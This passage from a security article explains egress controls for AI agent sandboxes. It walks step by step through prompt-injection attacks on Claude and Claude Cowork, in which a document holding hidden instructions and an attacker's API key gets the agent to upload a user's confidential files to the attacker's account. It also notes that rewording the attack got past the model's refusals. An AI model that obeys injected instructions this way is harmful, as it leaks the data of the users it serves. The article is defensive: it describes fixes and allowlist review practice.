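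Fixed network limits also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many would approve an unfamiliar host. After Anthropic added a sandbox that restricts file changes and blocks network access by default, prompts fell by 84%.

An egress proxy still has to compare names correctly. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports that Claude Code's network filter compared the suffixes of names that the operating system could interpret differently, a flaw fixed in version 2.1.90. With HTTPS, an ordinary proxy can read only the host and port, because the path, headers and content are encrypted. It can't tell a download from an upload unless it decrypts the traffic.

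### The right host, the wrong account

Many companies serve all their customers from one host, so the host name identifies the company that receives the data but not the customer whose account stores it. Three reports of the same weakness in Anthropic's products show how an attacker can use this.

Johann Rehberger first reported the attack on 25 October 2025 and demonstrated it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default list of permitted hosts included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's API. A malicious document could get Claude to save a user's earlier conversation and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but five days later it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that closing this one had been a mistake.

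In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same attack there:

1. A user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document found online.
2. The document contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account.
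3. Claude follows the instructions and sends a file to `api.anthropic.com` with the attacker's key.
4. The egress proxy finds the host on its list and forwards the request.
5. Anthropic's server accepts the key and stores the file in the attacker's account.

Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor ran this demonstration with Claude Haiku and got a similar result with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Rehberger had found that Claude often refused when it noticed a key in the text, but a reworded attack succeeded, so the model's resistance made the attack less reliable without preventing it.

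The attacker in this case supplies a credential instead of stealing one. Protections against stolen tokens don't help, because the key is valid, its owner wants it used, and it reaches the server it was meant for. Comparing host names more strictly wouldn't help either, since the host is the approved one.

Anthropic has since fixed the problem in Cowork with a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts requests to Anthropic's interface and forwards only those that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content, since those fetches wouldn't pass through the user's proxy. The fix is close to Rehberger's suggestion in October that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

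The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's server can't distinguish a request sent from Cowork with the attacker's key from the attacker's other requests. Only software on the user's side can detect that the request came from someone else's session.

Anthropic now regards an entry on a host allowlist as permission to use every function available at that host. Rehberger warned that other hosts on Claude's default list might allow similar attacks, and the list included services such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account. A developer reviewing an allowlist should therefore ask, for each entry, whether a stranger could have an account there and whether the agent could send data to that account.

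Suppose the shop lets its agent upload invoices to a file-sharing service, where an accountant collects them. A hostile email could contain an upload link for the attacker's folder on the same service. A general web tool that checks only the host would allow the upload. The shop can instead provide an `upload_invoice` tool that always uses the shop's credential and the accountant's folder, so the model chooses only the file. The tool should have no option to share a folder. Otherwise, the agent could still use the shop's account to invite the attacker to read the invoices.
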